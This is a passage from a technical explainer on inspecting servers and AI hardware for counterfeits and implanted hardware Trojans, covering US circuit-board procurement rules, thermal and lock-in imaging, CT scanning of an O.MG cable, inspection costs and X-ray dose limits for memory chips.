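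Worn parts sold as new are a more realistic danger for a data centre. In early 2025, buyers in several countries discovered that supposedly new Seagate hard drives had already run for thousands of hours. Sellers had reset the usage record that most software reads but overlooked a second log inside the drive. An X-ray would not have helped, because the drives were genuine.

Smugglers have also disguised genuine AI chips as cheaper products. In December 2025 American prosecutors described a network that replaced Nvidia labels with those of an invented company, "Sandkyan", to get the chips past export controls. In another case, in March 2026, prosecutors alleged that smugglers had sent real servers to China and set out non-working replicas for auditors to count. An auditor who reads only labels and serial numbers could miss both tricks. Switching on a few randomly chosen machines would expose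 the replicas.

### American rules on counterfeits and circuit boards

Levin wanted contractors to pay for replacing fake parts, and Congress passed a law to that effect at the end of 2011. The resulting rule, published in the Federal Register as *Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement* (2014), requires larger defence contractors to have a system for detecting and avoiding counterfeit electronics, including inspection, testing and tracing parts to their source. Contractors generally cannot charge the government for counterfeits or the repairs they cause.

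A newer measure, DFARS Case 2022-D011, concerns circuit boards. DFARS is the Defense Department's supplement to the federal purchasing rules. The Federal Register's contents page, *07/02/2026 Issue* (2026), lists the case as "Modifications to Printed Circuit Board Acquisition Restrictions". It is an advance notice, in which the department asked for comments before drafting a proposed rule. Read's *U.S. Defense Acquisition Regulation Systems Seeks Public Comment on PCBs* reproduces part of the official text, in which the department plans to focus on "the geographic point of fabrication for bare boards or partially manufactured boards".

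Section 4873 of title 10 of the U.S. Code (2022) forbids the Defense Department from acquiring certain printed circuit boards from China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, except in very small purchases. Redstone GCI's *DoD Seeks Feedback on 9 Areas in the PCB Acquisition Restrictions ANPR* (2026) explains that the law applies to boards in devices that route, connect, transmit or secure data and are commonly connected to a network. The board must also have a critical function in a non-commercial product, or belong to a military or other sensitive system. The ban could therefore cover a server in a command system but would normally not cover the same server used for payroll.

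According to Wiley's *DoD Considers Certification-Based Framework for Restricting Certain Printed Circuit Boards* (2026), a contractor seeking a waiver would have to provide manufacturing records and send the boards to an approved assembler or a government laboratory for independent testing before installation. The test plan would have to rule out unauthorised logic, malicious alterations and counterfeits, according to Redstone GCI.

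Crowell & Moring's *At Long Last, DoW Signals Rule Implementing PCB Prohibition and Commercial Exemptions* (2026) notes that the contractor and the testing facility would also have to keep all verification images for at least ten years or the life of the system, whichever is longer. If somebody discovered a new implant in 2032, inspectors could search old images for it without recalling the boards, much as the NSA meant to use its library of X-rays in 1984. This would work only if the images were sharp enough to show the implant.

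The ban takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the department estimates that an assembler needs 8 to 16 months to obtain its certification. An assembler that applied on the day of the notice would finish in March 2027 at the earliest, after the ban had begun.

A separate proposal, the Federal Register's *Federal Acquisition Regulation Prohibition on Certain Semiconductor Products and Services* (2026), would restrict federal purchases of certain chips from December 2027. The law behind it names three Chinese manufacturers, two of which make memory. Redstone GCI describes the proposal as relying on reasonable inquiries into the supply chain and allowing 72 hours to report a problem. Those inquiries might never reveal that a dealer had sanded a banned memory chip and printed another maker's name on it, but opening a sample and reading the markings on the die probably would.

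Cohen (2026), in *The Tectonic Shift in Electronic Supply Chain Assurance*, argues that the circuit-board proposal covers a board's origin much better than the parts on it. He runs Cybord, which has a commercial interest in component inspection, and he gives too little weight to the tests for waivers. But he is right about boards that need no waiver. If an American factory made a bare board and an American contractor soldered Hong Dark's memory chips onto it, the origin ban would not stop the sale. The buyer would still depend on the 2014 rule and the contractor's own tests.

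## Thermal imaging of running boards and chips

A thermal camera shows where a running server board uses power, which an X-ray image does not, so it can distinguish two packages that look alike under X-ray. For instance, an extra die in a memory chip may pass for a normal revision in an X-ray image, but it will warm the package once it starts to work. Failure analysts already use thermal cameras to find short circuits. Security researchers have mostly tried the method on hardware Trojans inside chips, so there is less evidence that it can detect implants on boards.

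### Comparing two heat maps

The inspector runs the same program on the suspect board and on a reference unit, at the same fan speed and room temperature. A bare chip takes tens of seconds to reach a steady temperature, according to *Novel Techniques for High-Sensitivity Hardware Trojan Detection Using Thermal and Power Maps* (Nowroz, Hu and colleagues, 2014). A server with heavy heat sinks can take many minutes. Software then averages a few hundred camera frames into a heat map, aligns it with the reference map and subtracts one from the other.

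Some difference will always remain, so the inspector has to compare it with the usual difference between clean boards:

$$z = \frac{T - \bar{T}}{s}$$

Here $T$ is the suspect board's temperature at one point, and $\bar{T}$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the temperatures of several clean boards at that point. If a small computer like the NSA's TRINITY drew half a watt and its heat spread over 20 cm² of board in a fan's airflow, the spot would warm by roughly 5°C. With $s$ = 1°C, $z$ would be 5 and the implant would stand out. At 50 milliwatts the rise would be half a degree, too small to distinguish from the ordinary variation between clean boards.

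A better camera would not help much with the smaller implant. Cooled infrared cameras have a noise of 10 to 20 millikelvin (thousandths of a degree), according to *Physical and Technical Basics*, a chapter of the 2010 textbook *Lock-in Thermography*. Uncooled cameras are much cheaper and two to four times less sensitive, but their noise is still far below 1°C.

Shiny metal, such as a solder joint, also distorts the reading. The textbook calls black paint a proven remedy, but few buyers would want to paint a server they plan to use. Subtracting the reference map removes part of the error, because the same joint is shiny on both boards.

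### Lock-in thermography

Heat spreads sideways as a device warms up, so a small source appears as a wide, faint blur. Lock-in thermography reduces the blur by switching the power on and off at a fixed rate, typically between 1 and 60 times a second. Software multiplies each camera frame by a sine wave at the same frequency and averages the results, then does the same with a cosine wave. A spot at a steady temperature adds equally to the positive and negative halves of each wave, so it cancels out, as do most reflections.

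The two averages, $S_0$ and $S_{90}$, give an amplitude and a phase for every pixel:

$$A = \sqrt{S_0^2 + S_{90}^2}, \qquad \tan\varphi = \frac{S_{90}}{S_0}$$

The amplitude $A$ measures how strongly the spot warms and cools, and the phase $\varphi$ measures how far its temperature lags behind the power. Breitenstein and Sturm (2018) point out in *Lock-in Thermography for analyzing solar cells and failure analysis* that the phase does not depend on how shiny the surface is. For a small isolated source, the phase does not depend on the power either, so a weak source can be as visible as a strong one.

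Pulsed heat fades quickly with distance. Its reach is the thermal diffusion length,

$$\mu = \sqrt{\frac{\alpha}{\pi f}}$$

where $f$ is the pulse rate and $\alpha$ is the material's thermal diffusivity, which measures how fast heat spreads through it. A flat heat wave shrinks to 37% of its strength over each diffusion length. The table uses typical diffusivities. The figure for a board is rough, since it depends on how much copper the layers contain.

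| Material | Diffusivity (mm²/s) | $\mu$ at 1 Hz | $\mu$ at 10 Hz | $\mu$ at 100 Hz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silicon | 88 | 5.3 mm | 1.7 mm | 0.53 mm |
| Board with copper layers, sideways | 10 | 1.8 mm | 0.56 mm | 0.18 mm |
| Plastic chip package | 0.4 | 0.36 mm | 0.11 mm | 0.04 mm |

The silicon figures agree with published values. Breitenstein and Sturm give about 2 mm at 10 Hz, and the textbook gives about 1 mm at 30 Hz, where the formula gives 0.97 mm.

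Faster pulses give a sharper image but a weaker signal, because each spot has less time to warm up. Packaging makes this trade-off worse. About 25% of a heat wave passes through half a millimetre of plastic at 1 Hz, but only 1% at 10 Hz. An inspector who leaves the package closed therefore has to pulse slowly and accept some blur.

The delay can also indicate depth, because a heat wave lags by one radian (57 degrees) per diffusion length. At 1 Hz, an extra 0.1 mm of plastic adds about 16 degrees of lag. InfraTec, which sells lock-in cameras, advertises them for analysing stacked chips. This use would help an inspector find a second die in a package, if they have a clean package of the same type to compare.

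Averaging many frames reduces the camera's random noise. If $N$ is the number of frames and NETD (noise equivalent temperature difference) is the noise of a single frame, the textbook gives the noise in the amplitude image as

$$A_{\text{noise}} = \frac{2 \times \text{NETD}}{\sqrt{N}}$$

The sine and cosine images each have a noise of $\sqrt{2}\,\text{NETD}/\sqrt{N}$, and combining them adds another factor of $\sqrt{2}$. The result, $2\,\text{NETD}/\sqrt{N}$, is the root-mean-square noise. The textbook calls it the average, but the true average is about 11% lower. A 20-millikelvin camera that records 10,000 frames has a noise of $2 \times 20/100 = 0.4$ millikelvin. Recording the frames at 100 per second takes 100 seconds.

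Averaging the same 10,000 frames of a steady scene would leave only 0.2 millikelvin of random noise. Unlike averaging, lock-in also removes the steady background and most of the sideways blur.

Very faint heat sources still take too long to image. Saß, Seifert and colleagues note in *Modulation to the Rescue* (2023) that a defect giving off microwatts typically changes the local temperature by microkelvins. Reducing the noise to 1 microkelvin with the same camera would take 1.6 billion frames, or about 185 days at 100 frames per second. Averaging over 100 neighbouring pixels would cut this to about two days but make the image coarser.

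### Simulated Trojans

Hu, Nowroz and colleagues (2013) tested comparing heat maps entirely in simulation in *High-Sensitivity Hardware Trojan Detection Using Multimodal Characterization*. They used three small circuits: an encryption circuit, a processor and an error-correcting decoder. For each, they simulated 100,000 chips with a Trojan that drew 0.05% to 0.25% of the chip's power. They also varied the transistors' dimensions by 20% to 40% to mimic imperfect manufacturing. This changed a chip's total power by 0.5% to 3% either way, so measuring total power would have missed the Trojans.

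Their software learned the normal heat pattern from 1,000 clean chips and set the alarm threshold so that 1% of clean chips would exceed it. In a second test they first converted each heat map into a power map. They divided the chip into 100 blocks and calculated how each block would warm the whole surface. This gives the equation

$$t = Rp + e$$

where $t$ is the list of measured temperatures, $p$ is the power of each block, $R$ contains the calculated effects, and $e$ is the measurement error. The software looks for the values of $p$, none of them negative, that best explain $t$. This partly undoes the blur. The table gives detection rates with 30% variation in the transistors, first from the heat map and then from the power map.

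| Trojan's share of the chip's power | Encryption circuit | Processor | Decoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 2% / 38% | 12% / 42% | 3% / 27% |
| 0.10% | 15% / 82% | 23% / 71% | 4% / 79% |
| 0.25% | 100% / 100% | 74% / 94% | 21% / 99.9% |

The power map is clearly better, but the simulation overstates its advantage. The same program generated the heat maps and calculated $R$, so $R$ described exactly how heat spread through each simulated chip. On a real chip, $R$ would contain errors. The test also included no camera noise, although the temperature scales on the example heat maps span only 0.15°C.

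Nowroz and colleagues dealt with the noise a year later. They added a fourth circuit and, in a test on the processor, gave the simulated camera 10 millikelvin of noise. A single frame gave poor results, but averaging 1,000 frames, or ten seconds of recording, brought the detection rate close to the noise-free rate. They also tried sorting chips into two groups without any clean chips for training. This removes the need for a reference, but the inspector can no longer set the false alarm rate in advance.

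The simulated circuits were less than half a millimetre across, while a large processor die measures about 26 by 33 mm. Nowroz and colleagues argue that chip size matters little, because detection depends on how much power the Trojan adds to its own block, and an inspector can examine a large chip one part at a time. At 5 micrometres per pixel, a 640 by 512 pixel camera would need more than 100 positions to cover such a die. This is feasible, but every part of the circuit must be active while the camera images it.

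### Trojans on a real chip

In *Thermal Scans for Detecting Hardware Trojans*, Cozzi, Galliere and Maurine (2018) scanned a real chip, a Xilinx FPGA with its metal lid removed. They loaded it with an encryption circuit and a small Trojan that ran whenever the encryption did. The Trojan took up 4 of the chip's 17,280 logic blocks, or 0.023%. Their single-pixel sensor scanned the die point by point. It cost $3,500 without the oscilloscope, compared with about $70,000 for an infrared camera, but took around 12 hours to map 160 by 160 points.

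The researchers switched the encryption circuit on and off ten times a second. The Trojan was easy to see in the phase image when it sat in an otherwise idle part of the chip. When they put it in the middle of the encryption circuit, the two heat maps looked identical, but they could still locate it with a Welch t-test, which compares the difference between two averages with the scatter of the measurements.

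In a second paper, *Exploiting Phase Information in Thermal Scans for Stealthy Trojan Detection* (2018), Cozzi, Galliere and Maurine applied the test to phase. They hid four tiny heaters, with a stated total power of 1 milliwatt, inside the encryption circuit. Changes in room temperature disturbed the amplitude maps so much that even two clean maps differed at dozens of points. The phase maps were steadier and revealed the heaters.

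The 1 milliwatt figure is doubtful. In the first paper, the team measured 3.23 milliamps at 1 volt for one heater built from the same three gates, so four heaters would draw about 13 milliwatts. The true sensitivity could be more than ten times worse than the second paper's figure.

The alarm threshold is also too low for a whole map. It allows a false alarm at about 5% of points, so about 160 of the map's 3,200 points could exceed it by chance. If the points are independent, the threshold would have to rise from 1.68 to about 4.8 to get one false alarm in a hundred maps. The team partly avoided this problem by first comparing two clean maps to see how much they normally differed.

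A larger weakness is that the clean and altered maps in the first paper came from the same chip, with the Trojan switched off and then on. This tests the sensor well, but an inspector has to compare two different chips. Hu and colleagues found that manufacturing differences could sharply reduce detection, and Cozzi's experiment did not include any such differences.

Saß and colleagues worked on a much more complex chip, an Intel H610 controller, which handles connections such as USB on a computer's main board. They wanted to help attackers and analysts find a particular circuit on an unfamiliar die. The chip has 12 separate power inputs, and they built a board to pulse one at a time, at 40 to 60 Hz. Pulsing the supply for the main logic warmed about 19% of the die.

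An inspector could use the same method to check whether anything outside the expected area responds. But on a commercial board, several of these inputs share one supply, so pulsing them separately would be hard. Switching a program on and off is a more practical way to create the rhythm.

### Dormant implants, heat sinks and hot neighbours

Unlike an unpowered implant, a dormant Trojan may still give off heat, because its trigger has to keep checking for the condition that activates it. Cozzi and colleagues looked for the trigger, which in their experiments switched on and off together with the encryption circuit. *Creation and detection of hardware trojans using non-invasive off-the-shelf technologies* (2018) also reports detecting a Trojan in both its dormant and active states by combining thermal and power measurements made with ordinary equipment. These results do not apply to a trigger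 that rarely switches.

Such a trigger gives off only the heat of its leakage current. Nowroz and colleagues acknowledge that this heat is sometimes too weak to measure, and propose heating the whole chip to increase the leakage. They also concede that a strong attacker can always design a Trojan that no measurement of this kind can detect.

Inspectors can also use lasers to examine dormant circuits. In laser logic state imaging, the inspector adds a small ripple to the supply voltage and scans a laser across the back of the die. The reflected light shows which transistors are on, even with the chip's clock stopped. *Trojan Awakener* (2021) applies this technique to dormant Trojans. The technique requires access to the bare silicon, so it suits laboratory samples better than a delivery of servers.

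An inspector could look for an unpowered part under a surface by applying heat from outside. *Lock-In Infrared Thermography* (2026) describes pulsing a laser at rates such as 2 Hz and using the phase of the temperature response to measure how well a material conducts heat. A hidden chip might show up because it conducts heat better than the plastic around it. But an X-ray would usually find the chip more easily because of its solder and wires.

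Researchers have also recently studied how to monitor chips after installation. *iThermTroj* (Elahi, Elshamy and colleagues, 2025) describes a Trojan that manipulates a chip's temperature data at random times and easily evades fixed-threshold detectors. Small classifiers trained to spot the changes improved the detection rate by 29.4% when the Trojan altered up to 80% of the data, but by only 14.3% when it altered up to 40%. *HeatSense* (2025) also concerns thermal anomalies in chips with many processors. An inspector with an external camera does not have to trust the chip's own temperature data, but cannot keep watching for months.

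Heat sinks are a more basic obstacle in a server. The camera records only the outside of the metal, which smooths out almost all the temperature differences beneath it. Removing the heat sink exposes the chip but leaves it without cooling. Nowroz and colleagues suggest replacing the heat sink with a transparent one, in which mineral oil flows behind a silicon window. They would either remove the chip's heat spreader and repackage the chip after the test, or test the die before packaging. Neither is realistic for a buyer of a thousand finished servers.

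Implants elsewhere on the board are easier to see, but they can be hidden by heat from the accelerators, the chips that do most of an AI server's computing. If an accelerator draws 1,000 watts and its power varies by 3% between units, the variation is 30 watts, or 300 times the power of a 100-milliwatt implant. Fans also blow the accelerators' heat across the board, so an ordinary heat map taken at full load is a poor way to find a small implant.

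An implant is easier to distinguish from the accelerator when it is farther away, if the inspector pulses the power. At 1 Hz, a point 5 cm from the accelerator is 28 diffusion lengths away, so less than a trillionth of the pulsing heat should reach it through the board, although some would still travel through the air. The implant's power must pulse too. If it draws constant power while the inspector switches only the accelerator, lock-in will remove its heat along with the rest of the background.

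Thermal imaging may work better on a server in standby. The accelerators are off, but the baseboard management controller and a few other parts stay on. An implant attached to the controller, like the one in Bloomberg's Supermicro story, would probably have power too. The inspector could then look for a small warm spot among a few watts of background heat. An implant powered by the main supply would be off and would need a separate test.

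Resolution limits what an inspector can learn from a warm spot. *Application of lock-in thermography for failure analysis* gives a resolution of about 5 micrometres for a thermal microscope, or 1.5 micrometres with a special lens pressed against the silicon. Such an image can show which part of a chip to examine, but it can't resolve individual modern transistors, which are far smaller.

### Combining thermal imaging with X-rays

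Suppose that an X-ray comparison misses 20% of implants and a thermal test misses 50%. If the misses are independent, an implant escapes both tests with a probability of $0.2 \times 0.5 = 10\%$. Suppose also that the X-ray test raises a false alarm on 1% of clean boards and the thermal test on 2%. The share of clean boards that fail at least one test is

$$1 - (0.99 \times 0.98) = 2.98\%$$

which is 298 boards in 10,000. The inspector could instead investigate only the boards that fail both tests.

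| Rule for investigating a board | Implants missed | False alarms among 10,000 clean boards |
|---|---|---|
| Fails the X-ray test | 20% | 100 |
| Fails the thermal test | 50% | 200 |
| Fails either test | 10% | 298 |
| Fails both tests | 60% | 2 |

The misses are unlikely to be independent. A tiny implant tends to contain little metal and use little power, so both tests are more likely to miss it. For example, half the implants might be small, with X-rays missing 35% of them and the thermal test missing 90%. For the other half, the rates might be 5% and 10%. The average miss rates are still 20% and 50%, but 16% of implants now get past both tests. In the worst case, the thermal test also misses every implant that X-rays miss, and the combined miss rate is 20%.

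A shared reference unit causes the same problem, because an implant in it would spoil both comparisons. The heat and power maps of Hu and colleagues are not independent tests either, since they calculated one from the other. Nowroz and colleagues expect thermal imaging to complement tests of timing and electric current because it shows where the chip uses power, but they left a combined test to future work.

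Combining thermal imaging with X-ray can reveal some implants that one method alone would miss. An implant with a large battery that sleeps for months would be invisible to a thermal camera but obvious in an X-ray image. A thermal camera could easily detect a working die hidden among the stacked dies of a memory chip, even if X-ray imaging missed it.

False alarms can overlap too. If a factory switches to a different voltage regulator, the new part may look different under X-ray and run warmer, so a clean board fails both tests. Overlap can lower the total from 298 to 200 at best. Repeating the tests would not clear these boards, because the new part really is different.

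When implants are rare, the extra alarms lead to many investigations for each additional implant found. If 5 boards in a delivery of about 10,000 contain implants, the X-ray test finds 4 on average. Adding the thermal test finds another 0.5 on average and produces 198 more false alarms, which is about 400 investigations for each additional implant. With the overlapping misses in the example, the figure rises to nearly 1,000.

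It may therefore make more sense to X-ray every board and use the thermal camera on those that fail the X-ray inspection. A suspicious part that runs warm without a known reason should go to the laboratory first. One that stays cool still needs an explanation, because at these rates the thermal test would miss half of the real implants.

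## The O.MG cable under CT, and what scanning costs

The O.MG cable looks like an ordinary USB cable but has a small computer and a radio in one of its plugs. Mike Grover, a security researcher who goes by MG, designed it for people who test their own organisation's defences. It charges a phone and carries data normally until an operator triggers it, for example from a smartphone. It can then type commands as if it were a keyboard, move the mouse pointer or record what the user types.

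*O.MG Cable*, by the American seller Hak5, compares the product with COTTONMOUTH-I, the NSA's implant in a USB plug, which cost about $20,000. That is about 170 times the price of the most basic O.MG cable, which cost $119.99 in December 2024, according to Tom's Hardware's *USB-C cable CT scan reveals sinister active electronics*. *O.MG Cable*, by the reseller Lab401, lists the current versions at €149 to €199.

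### A second die in the plug

On 4 December 2024, Jon Bruner of Lumafield published CT images of an O.MG cable with USB-C plugs. Lumafield makes CT scanners and rents them to manufacturers, so it had a commercial interest in finding something that a simpler X-ray would miss.

The company had already scanned two ordinary cables. According to TechSpot, one was an $11.69 Amazon Basics cable with a simple plug, and the other was Apple's $129 Thunderbolt 4 cable, which has much more complex electronics. In 2008 any chip in a USB plug was suspicious, but today it may be part of a legitimate, expensive cable. The antenna was a better clue because, as Bruner pointed out, no normal USB connector has one like it.

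A flat radiograph showed both the antenna and the microcontroller, which was enough to identify the cable as an implant. CyberInsider's *O.MG Cable Scan Is a Wake-Up Call for Hardware Security* attributes to Lumafield the stronger claim that flat X-rays would struggle to reveal such a design at all. Bruner's own post was more careful, and said that flat X-rays can detect major deviations such as an unexpected antenna or chip but can easily miss other features.

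The overlooked feature was a second die, stacked with the microcontroller in the same package and connected by its own bond wires. It was practically invisible in the radiograph because silicon absorbs few X-rays and the two sets of wires overlapped. CT separated the wires by height, although Lumafield's staff still had to adjust the display settings to see them.

CyberInsider identifies the second die as a storage chip. If so, Grover may not have hidden it, since several commercial Wi-Fi microcontrollers come with a flash memory die in the same package. The scan is still a useful test of CT, because a die that an attacker added to a genuine package would look similar.

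### How CT computes a volume

A CT scanner of this type has an X-ray source, a turntable and a detector, as Lumafield's *Inspecting electronics with industrial X-ray CT* (2025) describes. The turntable rotates the object through 360 degrees while the detector records a flat image at each of many angles. For each detector pixel, the software converts the measured intensity into the total attenuation along the beam's path:

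$$p = \ln\frac{I_0}{I} = \sum_i \mu_i\,x_i$$

Here $\mu_i$ is the attenuation coefficient of the $i$-th voxel on the path and $x_i$ is the distance the beam travels through it. The software has to calculate every $\mu_i$ from these totals.

Two views are not enough to show where the wires in a slice are. Suppose a slice has four voxels, in two rows and two columns. Two opposite corners each contain a wire that adds 5 to the total along any line through it, and the other two are empty. Every row and column then adds up to 5. Moving the wires to the other two corners gives the same sums, so views from above and from the side cannot distinguish the arrangements. A view along one diagonal can, because the sum along that diagonal is 10 for one arrangement and 0 for the other.

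A real volume can have billions of voxels, so the software usually takes a shortcut called filtered back projection. It sharpens each flat image, spreads the values back through the volume along the paths the X-rays took, and adds up the results from all the angles. The values reinforce one another where there is a dense object and largely cancel elsewhere. A scan should have about $\pi/2$ times as many views as there are pixels across the object, or about 3,100 views for 2,000 pixels. Many scans use fewer, which leaves some streaks in the image.

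The detector has a fixed number of pixels, so a larger object means larger voxels. The table assumes a detector 2,000 pixels wide and a feature at least three voxels across.

| Object | Width in the image | Voxel size | Smallest distinct feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| USB plug | 12 mm | 0.006 mm | 0.018 mm, a thin bond wire |
| Large processor package | 75 mm | 0.04 mm | 0.11 mm, a large solder bump |
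| Server board standing on its short edge | 300 mm | 0.15 mm | 0.45 mm, a small resistor |
| Complete server | 580 mm | 0.29 mm | 0.9 mm, a small chip |

Smaller features may still leave a trace. A wire 0.025 mm thick fills about a fifth of a voxel 0.05 mm wide, so the voxel appears to contain a much lighter material. The wire may show up as a faint line, but the inspector can easily miss it in the noise or hide it by choosing the wrong display settings.

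Finer detail also takes longer. A laboratory scanner described in slides from IEEE (2024) covered 7.35 by 5.75 mm in 12 minutes with voxels of 2.5 micrometres, and 1.47 by 1.15 mm in 30 minutes with voxels of 0.5 micrometres. Covering the larger area at the finer setting would take 25 scans, or 12.5 hours. Even at the coarser setting, a server board 45 by 30 cm would take about 3,200 scans and 27 days.

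Using fewer photons makes a scan faster but the image noisier. Halving the voxel size takes about 16 times as much radiation for the same object and the same noise in each voxel. A buyer therefore has to decide what to look for before asking what a scan costs.

### Scanner prices since 2022

Lumafield launched its Neptune scanner in 2022 for less than $3,000 a month. Metrology News' *Lumafield Introduces Next-Generation CT Scanning Platform* contrasted this with older industrial scanners that cost more than $1 million. By October 2025, Lumafield's *Neptune* advertised a scanner and software from $75,000 a year, more than double the 2022 price of less than $36,000 a year. The two packages may differ, but these figures don't show that prices fell after the launch.

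The $1 million benchmark also makes the newer machines look less expensive by comparison. Lumafield's *Ultra-Fast CT Scans in as Little as 0.1 Seconds* (2024) includes running costs in that figure. *Industrial CT Scanner Cost*, from the competing manufacturer ZEISS, gives a range of $100,000 to over $1 million. A buyer who kept a $100,000 scanner for five years would pay $20,000 a year before maintenance and software, well below the price of Lumafield's subscription.

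Renting a scanner by the day has also become more expensive. NXCT, Britain's national facility for laboratory CT, used to base its charges to companies on a rate of £1,500 a day. NXCT says the rate is now £1,800, and that academics pay about £1,000 on average, including help from staff.

A subscription lets a company start scanning without spending several hundred thousand dollars at once. Neptune also runs from an ordinary American wall socket and, according to Lumafield, doesn't need a dedicated technician. These advantages help a buyer who wants to examine a few suspicious parts. For a large delivery, the number of objects a scanner can handle in an hour matters more.

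### Scan times then and now

Metrology News reported that scans on Lumafield's equipment that used to take several hours could run in a minute or less. In October 2024 Lumafield announced scans in as little as 0.1 seconds, available to selected partners. When it later announced the general release of Triton, a factory scanner, it gave a time of as little as five seconds per part. The 0.1-second figure may be lower because it covers only image capture.

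A newer version of Neptune has also cut a 30-minute scan to 3 minutes with nearly the same image quality, according to Metrology News' *Lumafield Expands Industrial CT Platform* (March 2026). But most of these announcements concern batteries, packaging, medical devices and plastic parts. A battery maker who scans thousands of identical cells knows which defects to expect, whereas a server board is larger, contains more metal and could hold an implant almost anywhere.

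Machines designed for circuit-board factories are a better comparison. Shichiro's *Development of super high-speed CT X-ray automatic inspection system* describes the VT-X750, which the Japanese company Omron released in 2017. Its predecessor took about 70 seconds to inspect one customer's automotive board, but the production line needed a result within 37. Most factories therefore used the older machine for samples or a few important parts.

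Omron's older machine stopped at every angle to take an image. The new one moves continuously, and software corrects the resulting blur. This cut the time for one field of view from 7.7 to 3.2 seconds and the time for the customer's board to about 35 seconds. The board lies flat while the X-ray source and the detector move in circles around it, so the method is close to laminography, although Omron calls it CT.

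The VT-X750 takes boards up to 610 by 515 mm, according to Circuits Assembly's *Omron Debuts VT-X750 3D AXI*, so most server boards would fit. If each field of view covered 4 by 4 cm, a 45 by 30 cm board would need 96 fields and take about five minutes to scan. Shichiro gives the machine's resolution as 3 to 30 micrometres. The coarser end would suit solder joints and chips between the board's layers, but imaging the thinnest bond wires would require the finer end and many more fields.

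### A delivery of 10,000 servers

Suppose a buyer allows ten minutes per server, five for scanning and five for loading. A delivery of 10,000 servers would then take 1,667 machine-hours, which is about 69 days for one scanner running day and night, or a week for ten.

At Lumafield's entry price, one scanner costs $7.50 per server for a year. That is probably too low, because Neptune may be too small for a server board. Lumafield gives no public price for its larger scanner. A $1 million machine that lasts five years costs $200,000 a year, or $20 per server. Renting a scanner at NXCT's daily rate for 208 eight-hour days would cost £375,000, or £37.50 per server.

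Reading the images can easily take longer than making them. If software raises five false alarms per server, as Weiss's system might, and each takes five minutes to resolve, staff would spend 4,167 hours on them, two and a half times as long as the scanning takes.

Better software could reduce that time, but somebody would still have to judge the difficult cases. Exponent (2026), an engineering consultancy, warns that CT images of data-centre hardware contain many barely detectable features, and that some anomalies are harmless traces of manufacturing. Exponent sells this kind of analysis, so it has a reason to stress the need for experts. It also writes about hardware failures, where the investigator already knows that something is wrong. An inspector checking new servers has no failure to explain, so it is harder to decide when to stop looking.

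The buyer may also have to take each server apart. Lumafield's *Introducing Saturn* (September 2026) announced a scanner for large, dense objects and offered it for server boards, accelerator cards and network switches. The scanner can hold an object 580 mm across and 1,100 mm tall, so a thin server would fit standing on end. Lumafield's *Saturn* gives a weight limit of 100 kg, so Nvidia's DGX H100, an eight-accelerator server that weighs about 130 kg, would have to be taken apart first.

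Heat sinks are harder to scan through. Saturn's 225-kilovolt source can penetrate up to 25 mm of steel or 100 mm of light metal, but a heat sink for a powerful chip often has a solid copper base. Based on Hubbell and Seltzer's tables, a centimetre of copper lets through less than 0.2% of an 80 keV beam and about 14% of a 150 keV beam. The higher energy also reduces contrast, because a half-millimetre solder ball absorbs or scatters about 65% of the beam at 80 keV but only 20% at 150 keV.

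It therefore makes sense to remove copper heat sinks before scanning the chips beneath them. A technician would need to open the server and take off the heat sinks, then later clean the surfaces, apply new thermal paste and reassemble the server. The table includes an hour for this work, but a complicated AI server could take much longer. The hourly rates are assumptions.

| Cost | Assumption | Total | Per server |
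|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner | One year, from the entry-level subscription to a $1 million machine | $75,000 to $200,000 | $7.50 to $20 |
| Operating the scanner | 1,667 hours at $50 | $83,000 | $8 |
| Reading the images | 4,167 hours at $100 | $417,000 | $42 |
| Dismantling and reassembly | 10,000 hours at $50 | $500,000 | $50 |
| All of these | | $1.1 million to $1.2 million | $108 to $120 |

The scanner accounts for 7% to 17% of the total, so the buyer would still pay about $1 million even if the scanner were free. A factory could save most of the dismantling cost by scanning the boards before it fits the heat sinks. The buyer would then need to trust the factory's images and protect the boards from tampering after the scan.

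An ordinary server costs roughly $10,000, so the inspection would add a little over 1% to its price. An AI server with eight accelerators can cost $300,000 or more, so the inspection would add only about 0.04%. A buyer worried about a state attacker could reasonably consider the inspection affordable in either case.

For AI servers, delay could cost much more than inspection. A $300,000 server that loses its value over five years loses about $164 a day. If all 10,000 servers arrived together and went through one scanner, the average wait would be 35 days and would cost about $5,700 per server. Ten scanners would cut the cost of waiting to under $600 per server. Ten scanner subscriptions, used only for these servers, would cost $75 per server. The savings would be smaller if electricians and installers could not keep up with the faster scanning.

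These figures support the claim that inspection at scale is becoming affordable, but only for a coarse scan of each server. The improvement comes mainly from shorter scan times, since advertised prices have risen. Scanning the main boards of the same 10,000 servers at 2.5-micrometre voxels would take about 730 machine-years, so the buyer would have to reserve that resolution for a few samples or for small areas that already look suspicious.

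### Radiation dose to memory chips

X-rays can trap electric charge in a chip and change how it works. NXP's *Process for X-ray Inspection of Packaged Semiconductor Parts* (2021) therefore calls X-ray inspection "an invasive technique", even though it leaves the package closed. The chip maker advises controlling the total dose, which engineers often measure in rads (100 rads equal one gray, the modern unit).

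Lumafield's *Neptune electronics guidance* gives the example of a flash drive scanned 20 cm from the source with a half-millimetre copper filter. The drive would absorb about 2,000 rads an hour, or 6,000 in a three-hour scan. The guidance lists damage thresholds of 5,000 to 15,000 rads for flash memory and 15,000 to 50,000 for DRAM, a computer's working memory. A ten-minute scan at the same rate would deliver about 330 rads, far below either range.

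Some chip makers set much lower limits. Microchip's *PCB Inspection Guidelines* recommends no more than 15 rads for two of its FPGA families, because a higher dose could damage the circuitry that programs them. In Lumafield's example, a chip would reach that limit after 27 seconds. An inspector therefore needs a list of the sensitive chips on a board before scanning it.

In *DRAM damage due to X-Ray Inspections Post PCB Assembly*, Gupta, Chng and colleagues at Intel tested DRAM mounted in the same package as another chip. They found no immediate loss of performance at several times the manufacturer's recommended dose limit. The highest dose was 350 rads, only slightly more than a ten-minute scan delivers at Lumafield's example rate. The test could not rule out damage that appears later, though they expected it to affect only a small percentage of chips. AI accelerators also have DRAM in their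 packages, so scanning the processor exposes the memory beside it to X-rays.

Flash memory can survive much higher doses before it loses data. For *Effects of x-ray exposure on NOR and NAND flash memories*, Sharma, Sivakumar and colleagues worked with the American transport safety board, which often has to recover data from devices damaged in accidents. They filled two types of flash chip with a known pattern, exposed them to X-rays and read the pattern back. Ordinary radiography and CT scans caused no errors. The less sensitive type showed its first errors at 25,000 to 45,000 rads, while half an hour of ordinary radiography gives about 1,500.

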